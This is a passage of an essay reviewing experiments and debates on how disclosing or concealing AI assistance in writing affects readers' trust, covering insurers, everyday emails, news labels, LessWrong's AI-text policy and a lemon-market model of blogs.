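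Those who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that the judgment about typicality comes first, and that unusual conduct makes people wary enough to ask whether the person cares about the job and means what they say. The data are consistent with that order but can't establish it, as Schilke and Reimann acknowledge, because they varied only the disclosure. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, since fewer people will start to question the person's commitment and sincerity.

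Commitment and authenticity resemble the effort and personal contact that readers look for in a text. Typicality involves expectations, but here readers expect a person to do the work. An honest label does nothing to meet that expectation and shows readers that the writer hasn't met it.

### An insurer that lied

Falsely denying AI use goes further than not mentioning it. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested companies' false denials of AI use as well as their false claims to use it.

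In the experiment, 401 Americans imagined shopping for health insurance and finding a fictional company, PWXL, that claims either to use AI in its services or not to. A few months later, the customer falls ill and PWXL pays less of the cost than expected. The customer then learns whether the company used AI to calculate the cover. About 100 people saw each of the four combinations of claim and truth. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated their sense of betrayal, with items such as "I felt lied to", their attitude to the company, and how likely they were to renew.

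| What the company said and did | Betrayal | Attitude to company | Likely to renew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said it used no AI, and used none | 4.37 | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| Said it used AI, and did | 5.06 | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but used none | 5.20 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it used no AI, but did | 5.51 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

Customers' average betrayal score was 0.69 points higher when a company was honest about using AI than when it was honest about not using it (5.06 vs. 4.37). Using AI and denying it raised the score by another 0.45 points, to 5.51. On these averages, using AI accounted for about 60% of the total increase.

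Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare the company that falsely denied using AI with the one that truthfully denied it, and find a large difference. They do not test the 0.45-point difference between the company that lied and the one that admitted using AI, which is the comparison that isolates the lie. A rough calculation from their published averages and standard deviations gives that difference a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 points. So the lie probably did make people feel more betrayed, but the experiment is too small to show whether it mattered more or less than the AI use.

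The lie appears to matter less on the other two measures. Honest AI use lowered willingness to renew by 1.02 points, and lying about it lowered willingness by only another 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The lie may have had little effect because customers had already decided to leave.

The paper's conclusion that falsely claiming to use AI has no effect depends on the choice of comparison. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared the company that made this false claim (5.20 for betrayal) with one that truthfully claimed to use AI (5.06). The false claimant's score was 0.83 points higher than that of the other company that used no AI (4.37). This second comparison makes more sense for testing whether lying matters, because it holds what the company did fixed and varies what it said. Compared this way, both kinds of lie increased betrayal.

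All of this evidence concerns a health insurer, whose situation is very different from a writer's. The AI in the story decided how much money a sick person would get. Everyone in the experiment had been let down over their cover, and even the honest company that used no AI scored above the midpoint for betrayal. Americans were also already angry about insurers that use algorithms to refuse claims. A reader who learns that AI worded a column has lost much less, so the AI use itself might bother them less and the lie might account for more of their reaction. PWXL also made a false statement, while most writers who hide AI use say nothing about it.

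### Messages that nobody suspects

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied the more common case, in which nobody mentions AI. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex: a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers lightly edited them. They told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that Alex had generated the whole message with AI and changed nothing, and a third that either was possible. They told the fourth group nothing about AI.

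Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined these into one score, in units close to a standard deviation, with zero as the average:

| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as they would have judged a human writer. This was in November 2024, when 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

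Even people who knew that either Alex or AI could have written the email gave Alex most of the benefit of the doubt. If their score was an average of the scores for the two certain cases, weighted by how likely each seemed, they put the chance of AI at about 19%. Zhu and Molnar point out that people may not average like this. Wrongly accusing a friend of sending a machine-written thank-you note is worse than being a little naive, so people may assume the sender wrote it unless they have proof otherwise.

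The published version of the study, in *Computers in Human Behavior* (2026), adds a second experiment with 654 people, seven months after the first (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). The new messages included an online dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and the results were the same. Participants also estimated how much time and thought the sender had put in and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Differences in perceived mental effort and accuracy accounted statistically for the whole penalty.

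In an article for The Conversation, part of which the University of Michigan reproduces, Molnar reports that people who often use AI to write assumed a human author when nobody mentioned AI, just as other people did. He had expected them to suspect AI use in others. When they knew AI had been used, they penalised it slightly less than other people did.

The drop from 0.39 to −0.94 is far larger than the one in the dismissal-letter experiment. The kind of text and the wording of the disclosure both affect the size of the penalty, and Zhu and Molnar chose an extreme case, in which Alex only pressed a button. Participants read the message and then learned from the researchers that AI had written it, so Alex neither disclosed the AI use nor was caught. Finding out this way may feel more like exposure than disclosure, so some of the 1.33-point gap could be resentment at not having been told.

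Readers respond similarly to public posts. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, rework six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. They then showed 214 LinkedIn users an unlabelled mix of originals and reworked posts. On average, participants found the AI versions about as trustworthy as the originals. When asked which posts were written entirely by humans, they were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, and when unsure they tended to assume the writer was human.

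The prompt made some difference. The most elaborate one asked the model to add one idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated those posts as more trustworthy and transparent, although the model had made up the added idea. The posts were also slightly easier to recognise as AI. A writer who does not disclose AI use can therefore do better than an honest human writer. Röttger and colleagues also found this when readers gave more money to people whose paragraphs were AI-assisted.

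### When silence pays

A writer who has used AI and cares only about reputation faces a simple gamble. Disclosing costs some trust for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless somebody finds out, and then it costs more. Let *D* be the trust lost by disclosing and *E* the trust lost through exposure, both measured against silence that nobody sees through, and let *p* be the probability of discovery. The expected loss from silence is *p* × *E*, so silence is the better bet whenever *p* × *E* is less than *D*. The two options break even at

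$$p^* = \frac{D}{E}$$

In a hypothetical case where disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25, a writer who thinks the chance of discovery is below 40% (10/25) can expect to lose less trust by saying nothing. If exposure lowers trust by only 12.5 points, that threshold rises to 80%. If exposure lowers trust no more than disclosure does, saying nothing is never the worse choice for trust.

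Nobody yet has the numbers needed to apply the formula to real writing. Zhu and Molnar measured what happens when recipients know about the AI, but did not separately test what happens when someone exposes the sender. *The transparency dilemma* shows that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, so the break-even probability is below 100%, but its tasks and judges vary too much to give one ratio for bloggers or columnists.

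The chance of discovery is probably low for a single text, at least if it depends on readers noticing, but it builds up for people who publish often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each undisclosed post carries an independent 2% risk of exposure, and that one exposure is enough to mark the writer as someone who hides AI use. The chance of at least one exposure passes 40% with the 26th post. A weekly columnist would reach that point in half a year, while a job applicant who sends one cover letter would face that 2% risk only once. The applicant may also have the job by the time anyone finds out.

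Readers create much of this incentive. The more they punish people who admit to using AI, the larger *D* becomes, and the more likely discovery has to be before disclosing becomes the writer's better option. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can come across as more articulate without losing standing unless they admit to using AI, and added, "And why would they?" People who can't or won't use AI are at a disadvantage, and people who admit to using it do even worse.

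A disclosure rule changes people's incentives only if they expect it to be enforced. Otherwise, conscientious people comply and take the penalty for disclosing, while everyone else keeps quiet. Schilke and Reimann therefore want any mandate to be robustly enforced. They also suggest presenting AI use as a normal part of the job, which would lower *D* instead of raising *p*. Glessmer doubts that AI detectors are good enough to enforce a rule, and asks whether people should want AI use to seem legitimate. If readers are right to value human effort, teaching them to overlook its absence would increase disclosure by giving up part of what disclosure was meant to protect.

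The formula also leaves out writers who think hiding AI use is wrong. They have a reason to disclose it even when the chance of discovery is zero.

### How the argument about expectations fares

Concealing AI use seems to do some harm of its own. People punish AI use more when it is exposed than when it is disclosed, and customers probably felt more betrayed by the insurer that denied using AI than by the one that admitted it. This fits one prediction of the argument that hidden AI authorship wrongs readers by creating a false impression.

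Disclosing AI use reduced trust in all 13 experiments, and softer wording never removed the penalty, which was very large for everyday messages. This contradicts the prediction that honesty should do little harm. A defender of the argument could reply that losing trust in someone is different from thinking they have done wrong. One of the trust questions in the dismissal-letter experiment was whether people would be comfortable giving the director an important task that they couldn't monitor. Someone could answer no because they now think he cuts corners, without feeling that he has deceived anybody.

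This reply is only partly convincing. Participants who knew that Alex had used AI called Alex "lazy" and "insincere", which are criticisms of character. The insurer's use of AI also raised betrayal scores even when the company told the truth about it, on a scale that asked people whether they felt lied to. Either people feel wronged by AI use that nobody has hidden, or they report betrayal when they are only disappointed. In the second case, the 0.45 points added when the insurer denied using AI are also weaker evidence of a wrong.

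The argument is stronger if it assumes that readers expect a person to have done the work and expect to be told if one didn't. Someone who discloses AI use breaks only the first expectation, while someone who is exposed breaks both. This fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does. On this version, a label prevents deception, but readers are still disappointed that a person didn't do the work, so concealment is one of several harms.

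Readers' beliefs about the author explain their objections better than the view that AI wording is bad in itself. Alex's emails were the same whatever participants believed about them, and people liked them until they learned where they came from. Readers of the LinkedIn posts didn't rate the AI versions lower either. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, readers objected mainly because they believed the author hadn't made the effort or said what they really felt. This is closer to Battisti's view that some things count only if the right person does them. It suggests that a label saying what the author did might recover some of the loss, though the failure of "AI only proofread this" is a reason not to expect too much.

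## Does labelled AI-assisted writing keep its value?

An honest label prevents deception, but the writing may still lose some of its value. How much it loses depends on what people value in it. People may want readers to think the text is good, or they may want it to be useful, so that readers believe it, act on it or change their minds. The author may care most about their own reputation. A reader may want to choose whether to read AI-assisted work, and how sceptically. A label can protect one of these and damage another. Readers who see the label on a recipe might respect its author less, but the recipe can still make a good dinner. A reader who skips an essay because of its label gets nothing from the essay but has made an informed choice.

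### How good readers think the text is

Readers like fiction and poetry less when they think AI wrote them. Sixteen experiments published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* tested this on about 27,500 people in the United States between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read a poem or a short piece of prose, nearly always written by ChatGPT, and were told that either AI or a person had written it. In nearly every experiment, those who were told AI wrote it rated it lower for creativity, quality, enjoyment or general appeal.

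The researchers spent most of the series looking for factors that would shrink or enlarge this penalty, with little success. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about humans in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger once, then had no effect in two further attempts. Having participants first read an article about AI's emotional abilities made no difference.

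The last experiment used five prize-winning stories from a competition held between 2018 and 2022, so people had almost certainly written them. Appeal fell by 0.39 points whether readers thought AI had written the story or a person had written it using AI. A fiction writer who discloses AI assistance therefore seems to get no credit for their own part of the work, at least when the label doesn't specify what that part was.

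The result was very different for abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge abstracts that each came in three versions: the original, a rewrite by a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), and one the model generated from the rest of the paper. About half the participants knew which was which. In side-by-side comparisons, those participants chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time, while readers without labels had no clear favourite.

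The label may have helped because people read an abstract to find out quickly what a paper contains, and an AI edit that makes it clearer doesn't cast doubt on who did the research. Participants praised the edited versions for combining a researcher's substance with better wording. They were also unusually sympathetic, since all of them had used language models.

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that transparency itself raises trust, but their data only partly support this. On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust in AI-edited abstracts was 0.28 without a label and 0.83 with one, and trust in human-written abstracts was 0.38 and 0.78. For fully generated abstracts, it barely differed, at 0.51 and 0.54. The team bases its claim on the labelled averages being clearly above zero when the unlabelled ones were not, which does not test the difference between them.

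### Whether readers still use it

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, compared usefulness with trust. They showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. After reading it, participants learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI "to refine and present their thoughts", or that AI had written it without any oversight. They then rated JT's trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use the information in forming their own opinion, both from 1 to 7:

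| Who wrote it | Trust, email | Trust, post | Would use it, email | Would use it, post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 | 5.20 |
| JT with AI | 5.38 | 4.80 | 5.46 | 4.74 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.30 |

AI assistance did not detectably change trust in the email's sender, but it lowered trust in the post's writer by 0.8 points. Across both formats, readers were about as willing to use the assisted message as the human one, and much less willing to use one that AI had written alone. Unlike in the fiction experiments, having a person do part of the work made a large difference.

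The wording of the disclosure may explain some of this, because it credited JT with the thoughts and AI only with their presentation. But the same wording didn't protect the post. Perhaps readers expect a colleague's email to be efficient and a post to be personal. Sahebi and colleagues also made the post more informal than the email, so style could have contributed.

Readers who say they would use some information may not be persuaded by it. In an article for UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, Luca Cian describes two experiments on belief in news, published in 2022, with more than 4,000 participants. The label "AI-generated" reduced trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. Such a label makes readers more cautious but no better at telling true reports from false ones. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues,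 2026) describes similar results from another team's work on headlines, where readers apparently took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the writing.

These results may not carry over to arguments. Readers usually have to trust whoever wrote a news report, but they can weigh an argument's reasons for themselves. A label would therefore probably reduce belief in a report more than agreement with an argument. In Röttger and colleagues' persuasion test, which used no labels, AI-assisted paragraphs lost their advantage over human ones when AI had hardly changed the impression of the writer. A label that corrected this impression might also remove the advantage, while leaving the reasons as persuasive as before.

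An AI label may also affect readers' behaviour less than it affects their ratings. In one of the fiction experiments, 864 participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece of writing, and the AI label had no detectable effect on how many did so.

### What readers think of the author

Disclosing AI use lowers readers' opinion of the author most in personal writing, and lowers it more as the disclosed share of AI text rises. The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), which used 18 texts of six kinds, including encyclopedia entries, campaign speeches, diary entries and letters of thanks. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the texts, and the researchers translated them into Japanese and made minor corrections.

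Each of 261 participants in Japan read four of the texts and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had "generated or edited" a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They highlighted that share of the sentences, chosen at random, and asked for the same ratings again. The analysis used 990 pairs of ratings, five for each combination of text and percentage. The higher the percentage, the more the author's ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less readers wanted further contact.

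The trustworthiness score used to measure these losses is the sum of six ratings, each from −3 to +3, so a fall of six points in the total means an average fall of one point per question. The published slope for the share of AI is −3.24, but the paper does not give its unit. The unit can't be the whole range from 0% to 100%, because the model's baseline of −4.68 would then be the change for an author who had supposedly used no AI, and many readers thought better of those authors.

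The figures make sense if the unit is one standard deviation. Percentages spread evenly from 0 to 100 have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 31.6. For a descriptive text and a reader with average knowledge of AI, the expected change per question at a disclosed percentage *s* is then

$$\Delta = \frac{-4.68 - 3.24 \times \frac{s - 50}{31.6}}{6}$$

This gives a rise of 0.07 points at 0%, a fall of 0.78 at 50% and a fall of 1.63 at 100%, which is a large loss on a seven-point scale. Reading the slope as the full effect of going from no AI to all AI would give about half a point per question, less than a third of the likely figure.

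The same method gives these changes per question when the disclosed share is 50%:

| Kind of writing | Trustworthy | Caring | Competent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing (encyclopedia entry, news report) | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.64 |
| Exploring (academic essay, policy report) | −0.69 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| Imagining (novel, prose poem) | −0.60 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| Convincing (campaign speech, apology) | −0.77 | −0.59 | −0.40 |
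| Reflecting (diary, thoughts on a career) | −0.84 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| Interacting (letter of thanks, email to a friend) | −1.11 | −0.92 | −0.34 |

On trust, only letters and emails to other people differ clearly from descriptive writing. Perceived competence fell with AI use in these messages and in persuasive writing, but by less than in descriptive writing, although Nakano and colleagues write that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in both.

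The results for letters fit Battisti's view that some things count only if the right person does them. More surprisingly, diaries lost about as much trust as encyclopedia entries. They should have lost far more if readers mind AI most where they most expect a human author. Readers may care less about sincerity when the writing isn't addressed to anyone. An apology is addressed to someone, and one participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it.

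Some of the comments show how much disclosure can change the way people read. After the highlighting appeared, readers complained of mechanical or unnatural style in 132 comments, although the words had not changed and the unhighlighted sentences came from the same model. When the researchers said that a text contained no AI, many readers praised the author. One described the writer of a GPT-4o text as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere". An author can evidently benefit from claiming to have used no AI, even if the claim is false.

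As in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, these participants formed an opinion of the author before learning about the AI. They also answered the same questions twice with one new fact in between, which may have encouraged them to change their answers. A label at the top of a text might do less damage.

News organisations also lose standing. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of an item at once to see how much each one matters. Their 683 participants judged news with labels naming the task AI had done. Every task reduced perceived trustworthiness, though by different amounts.

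Trusting News, a US organisation that advises journalists, reports tests of AI labels in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put the labels on real stories, with a link to a survey. Of those who answered, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said more likely. People who click through to a survey about AI probably have strong views on it, and the respondents were also 92% white and very highly educated.

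Trusting News also ran a more controlled test, in which 3,995 Americans read invented news stories with or without a label. Trust in the news organisation fell slightly but measurably when the label said AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents. It also fell when the label said AI had written the first draft, but that drop could be due to chance. This pattern is strange if readers mainly object to AI wording, because transcription adds none. In a second experiment, with 2,008 people and two real news brands, a label on an AI-assisted translation made almost no difference.

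### Which readers mind

At most, experience with AI reduces the penalty for disclosing AI use in some kinds of writing. In the Japanese study, trust fell about a fifth less steeply as the percentage rose for readers who rated their AI skill one standard deviation above average. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the skill that mattered was using AI or recognising it. Frequent AI users also reacted more favourably in the newsroom survey, where more than 40% of weekly users said a label made them more likely to trust the story. But familiarity with AI made no consistent difference in the fiction experiments, and Schilke and Reimann found no effect of it.

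In the first Trusting News experiment, people who knew more about how journalists work had the most confidence in an unlabelled story and the least in a labelled one. Those who knew little barely reacted to the label. Labelling could therefore reduce confidence most among a newspaper's best-informed readers. Mattis and colleagues found that reactions also depended on political position and on what people knew about AI in journalism, and they sorted readers into five groups with different preferences. An average penalty can hide large differences between readers.

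People may not foresee their own reactions to AI-assisted writing. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how disclosure of AI help would affect their view of a text, and the average answer was 4.17, slightly more favourable than neutral (4). The same people rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7. Yet those who read JT's post thought clearly less of him if he had used AI.

### Whether readers can choose

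A label can succeed even if it lowers trust. In the newsroom survey, 30% thought news organisations should never use AI. A label lets these people avoid work they object to, and some of the fall in trust comes from telling them something they wanted to know. Readers only have this choice if they notice and understand the label.

Many readers miss labels. In the second Trusting News experiment, more than 80% noticed a label at the bottom of an article or beside it. Only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon, and for translations the figure was 26%. Trusting News suggests that a label readers must click to see may be a "happy medium", because it discloses AI use without attracting unwanted attention. That may protect the newsroom, but it doesn't inform readers who never see the label. Readers can miss even a plain statement. About a fifth of Sahebi and colleagues'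 participants who had just been told that AI was involved gave the wrong answer when asked who wrote the text.

Readers who notice a label may not know what it means. The University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* (2024) describes an experiment in which readers saw a news story about the sweetener aspartame under one of five bylines: a staff writer; a staff writer with an AI "tool", "assistance" or "collaboration"; or AI alone. Most readers thought humans had done most of the work whichever byline they saw, but they had very different ideas of what the AI had contributed. The more they thought AI had contributed, the less credible they found the story. Some assumed that "staff writer" involved AI because the byline didn't name a person. If readers have to guess, a writer who used AI to check spelling may get the same reaction as one who had it write the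 story.

A clear label can shift readers' attention from guessing who wrote a text to judging its content. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, participants who didn't know who had written an abstract looked for clues, such as clumsy phrases or a standard opening, and often drew the wrong conclusion. Those who knew focused more on the content, for example asking whether the abstract gave any figures for its results.

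Labels may also prompt people to check facts. Prajod and colleagues gave participants tokens that they could spend to see the source behind a news article. Participants checked the source for 31% of articles without a label, 42% with a one-line label and 46% with a detailed one. But most said they checked because they were curious about the topic, and fewer mentioned trust.

### How much a label should tell readers

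The evidence on longer labels conflicts. Prajod and colleagues analysed answers from 34 people, after excluding six who had missed a label in at least one session. Everyone first read four articles without labels, then two sets of four with either one-line or detailed labels. One-line labels had no clear effect on trust. Detailed labels reduced trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.94 without a label to 9.18 on a scale from 3 to 15, but made no difference to trust in political ones. Participants would have subscribed to the fictional outlet in 50% of sessions without labels, 44% with one-line labels and 28% with detailed ones.

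Trusting News found that more detailed labels increased confidence in the news organisation. Its first experiment started with a label saying only that AI was used, then added how it was used, that a human had reviewed the work, and why the newsroom had used AI. Confidence rose with each addition, but it was still highest for stories with no label or with one saying that no AI was used.

The Trusting News result deserves more weight because the experiment had over a hundred times as many participants. The two studies also tested different things. Prajod and colleagues' short label for light AI use said, in effect, only that AI had "added an extra layer" to the editing, while the long one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. The long label therefore disclosed more AI use as well as more detail, and the extra AI use could explain readers' lower trust. The study's tiny sample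 and the fixed position of its unlabelled session are further reasons for caution.

Two-thirds of Prajod and colleagues' participants preferred the detailed label anyway. Most of those who preferred one line suggested adding a link or icon for more information. This would suit readers who want different amounts of detail, provided the visible line describes what AI did. If it reads only "AI-assisted", with the rest behind a link, most readers will have to guess what AI did.

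Labels could also state how much AI was used. The Japanese results suggest that readers distinguish between small and large shares. They often described AI use as appropriate and merely assistive, and 68% of the comments saying so came from readers who had seen a figure below 50%. But a percentage doesn't show what the AI contributed. A model may supply an essay's central claim while writing only a tenth of the text, or rewrite nine-tenths of it and change only the style.

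A label can also state who takes responsibility. Participants interviewed by Prajod and colleagues liked that the long label said a journalist had approved the article and gave an email address for reporting errors. These details restore some of what testimony offers, because they tell readers that someone has vouched for the article and can answer questions about it. Neither study isolated the effect of this assurance, because the Trusting News labels mentioned human review only after explaining how AI was used, and the smaller study's long label combined all the information.

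A label at the end, like Vanderbilt's, reaches readers after they have formed an impression of the author, so the argument about false impressions favours putting it at the top. Prajod and colleagues put theirs there and told participants to read it, but some still missed it. Trusting News compared labels below, beside and hidden within an article, but not above it.

### Would "50% AI written" help?

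LessWrong, the forum where TsviBT's essay on testimony appeared, tried marking the AI text itself. Its announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, introduced blocks that show where AI output begins and ends and which model produced it. Authors must use them for text that a model wrote or substantially edited. Some commenters disagreed about what labels are for.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini model along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought the rule would force him to put several of his popular posts in blocks, and that readers would take a block to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". He said he would probably have ignored the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested letting authors choose from a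 range of tags showing how much AI was involved.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that such a tag would achieve almost none of the policy's goals. Writers on the forum often report their own experience, saying that a result surprised them or that an argument felt wrong. If a model made up some of those reactions, a post labelled "50% AI written" still fails as testimony, because it mixes invented experiences with real ones.

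Habryka is right about the percentage. Suppose a post reports ten things its author noticed, and a model invented five of them. A reader who sees "50% AI" knows something is wrong but not which five to disregard. A block around the AI passages would solve this, but it would work badly for a writer like Nanda, whose words are mixed with the model's in the same sentences.

Nanda's worry about reputation also has some support. Readers in the fiction experiments penalised AI-assisted stories as heavily as fully AI-written ones. One commenter on LessWrong said that posts described as moderately AI-assisted had always been as much a waste of time as pure AI output. Another disagreed and named an author whose partly AI-written posts were consistently valuable. But JT's email and the edited abstracts show that readers can value assisted work when they understand the human contribution.

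Nanda then proposed a different label, in which authors would declare that they stood behind a piece as fully as if they had written all of it. He added that he would cut any false testimony the model had introduced. This label addresses Habryka's objection much better than a percentage does, because the author takes responsibility for every sentence, including reports of his own experience. It also gives readers the information they most need if they plan to rely on the post.

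The objection to this label was that authors can't be trusted to apply it correctly. One commenter replied that many people, including some of the forum's most respected users, had been surprisingly bad at judging whether they stood behind AI-edited text. Röttger and colleagues' experiments support this, since writers approved AI paragraphs that gave readers a different picture of them. Authors can therefore sincerely promise to stand by a text and still be mistaken. As a compromise, the moderators offered to check heavily edited posts on request, after which authors could publish them without a block.

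Nanda's case was easier than he feared, because Habryka regarded transcription followed by light editing as a separate matter that needed no block, and the forum's AI detector had scored all four posts Nanda listed at zero. This exempted his posts but did not make the label any less damaging. Someone who relies more heavily on AI but checks every sentence would still have to use the same block as someone who checked nothing.

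## What does hidden AI writing do to trust in other writers?

Hidden AI writing can also harm writers who had no part in it. A blogger who writes without AI competes for attention with people who publish AI text under their own names. If readers can't tell them apart and grow wary of all unfamiliar essays, the blogger loses readers too.

dynomight worries that blogs are turning into "a sort of lemon market". The idea comes from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof about used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang. Sellers know whether their car is a lemon and buyers don't. As *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains, buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth. Owners whose good cars are worth more than that to them won't sell. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars drop out.

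Readers spend time, not money, on most essays. dynomight expects people who keep running into AI essays to read less, at least by writers they don't already know. Fewer people will then bother to write, which raises the share of AI text and drives away more readers.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a human-written essay is worth 10 to a reader, an AI-written essay is worth 2, and reading either one costs 5 in time and attention. The reader can't tell them apart in advance but knows the share *h* that people wrote. On average, an unknown essay is worth

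$$V(h) = 10h + 2(1 - h) = 2 + 8h$$

Reading an unknown essay is worthwhile only if it is worth at least 5 on average, so *h* must be at least 0.375. If *h* is 0.3, the average is 4.4, and a sensible reader stops reading unknown essays. The reader then misses the 30 essays in every 100 that would have left them 5 points better off.

Suppose half the AI essays carry an honest label. The reader skips those 35 and is left with 65, of which people wrote 30, or about 46%. An unlabelled essay now has an average value of about 5.7, which makes it worth reading again. Labels on 20 of the 70 AI essays would be enough to reach the threshold. Disclosure by a minority of AI users can therefore get human writers read again, even if the other AI users keep hiding their use of it. Those who disclose gain nothing, because nobody in the example reads labelled essays.

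The example's most important assumption is that an AI essay is worth less than the effort of reading it. If it were worth 6, essays would be worth reading whatever the share written by AI, and human writers would have no lemon problem. Readers in several experiments liked unlabelled AI text at least as much as human text, so the assumption is doubtful for people who only want clear information. It is more plausible for those who want testimony or contact with a particular person, because better prose doesn't supply either.

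The example also assumes that readers know how much AI text there is and interpret a missing label correctly. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that readers take unlabelled text to be human-written and trust it too much. In the example, they would value each unlabelled essay at 10 when the average value was 5.7.

Finally, the reader in the example has to finish every essay and knows nothing about its author. If readers could always recognise AI text after spending 1 point of effort, and then stopped, reading would be worthwhile as long as people wrote at least a sixth of the essays. Readers can also judge a familiar author by past work, separately from other writers, so hidden AI writing mostly harms newcomers.

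Human writers who lose readers may start using AI themselves instead of giving up. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this choice formally. In its model, when nobody has to disclose and AI quality is moderate, creators whose audiences care most about authenticity still do their own work while the rest use AI. When AI quality is high enough, all creators use it.

In Persuasion's *You Can't Trust Anything Anyone Writes*, Talia Barnes suggests another way for AI use to spread. An employee who gets a congratulatory email that the boss clearly generated with AI may begin to suspect colleagues of doing the same, and then stop making the effort to write their own messages. This can happen even if nobody tries to work out whether a message is worth reading. People put in effort when they think others do, and hidden AI use makes that harder to believe. Barnes offers no data, but the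 account is plausible for workplaces, where people can't stop reading their email.

### Who already suspects AI?

Some readers accuse authors of using AI when nobody has disclosed any. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories. He had a language model score how strongly each review alleged AI authorship, and 38 (4.4%) passed his threshold. The rate was below 6% in every category except books about generative AI, where it was 35.1%, although that was only 13 flagged reviews of three titles.

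Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven of the 36 reviews that clearly made an accusation gave no evidence for it. "AI-generated" seems to be turning into a general insult for dull or repetitive writing. Some reviewers cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, while frequent users of language models tend to suspect flawless grammar, so a human author can apparently arouse suspicion with either.

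An author's subject may also affect whether readers suspect AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about history, gardening or self-help. Some of the extra suspicion may be justified, since books about AI may contain more AI text.

The accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. Books that attracted at least one accusation had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, against 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the sample included only bestsellers, so the study would have missed any books that suspicion kept off the lists.

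Readers of technical blogs report much harsher reactions. The newsletter Write That Blog asked what they do when they think a post is AI-assisted or AI-authored, and got 668 responses:

| Reaction | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Leave immediately | 78% |
| Avoid the author in future | 71% |
| Downvote the post where possible | 57% |
| Try to finish but lose interest | 17% |
| Continue only if the insights seem authentic | about 15% |

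The respondents are not typical readers, since the newsletter advertised the survey on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn, anyone could answer anonymously, and people who hate AI writing had the most reason to respond. Of the respondents, 85% gave the highest possible rating for how much the issue mattered to them. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of what they do, which may be harsher than their actual behavior. Still, a small group of determined downvoters can bury a post on a site that ranks by votes, and 71% of respondents said they would hold a suspicion against everything else the author writes.

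Readers have some reason to be suspicious. In the newsletter's companion survey of 181 writers, *Why developers use LLMs to write blog posts*, 73% had not disclosed their use of a language model. But 72% of those who generated drafts said they had edited them substantially, and a reader who stops at the first suspicious phrase won't find out how much of the thinking was the author's.

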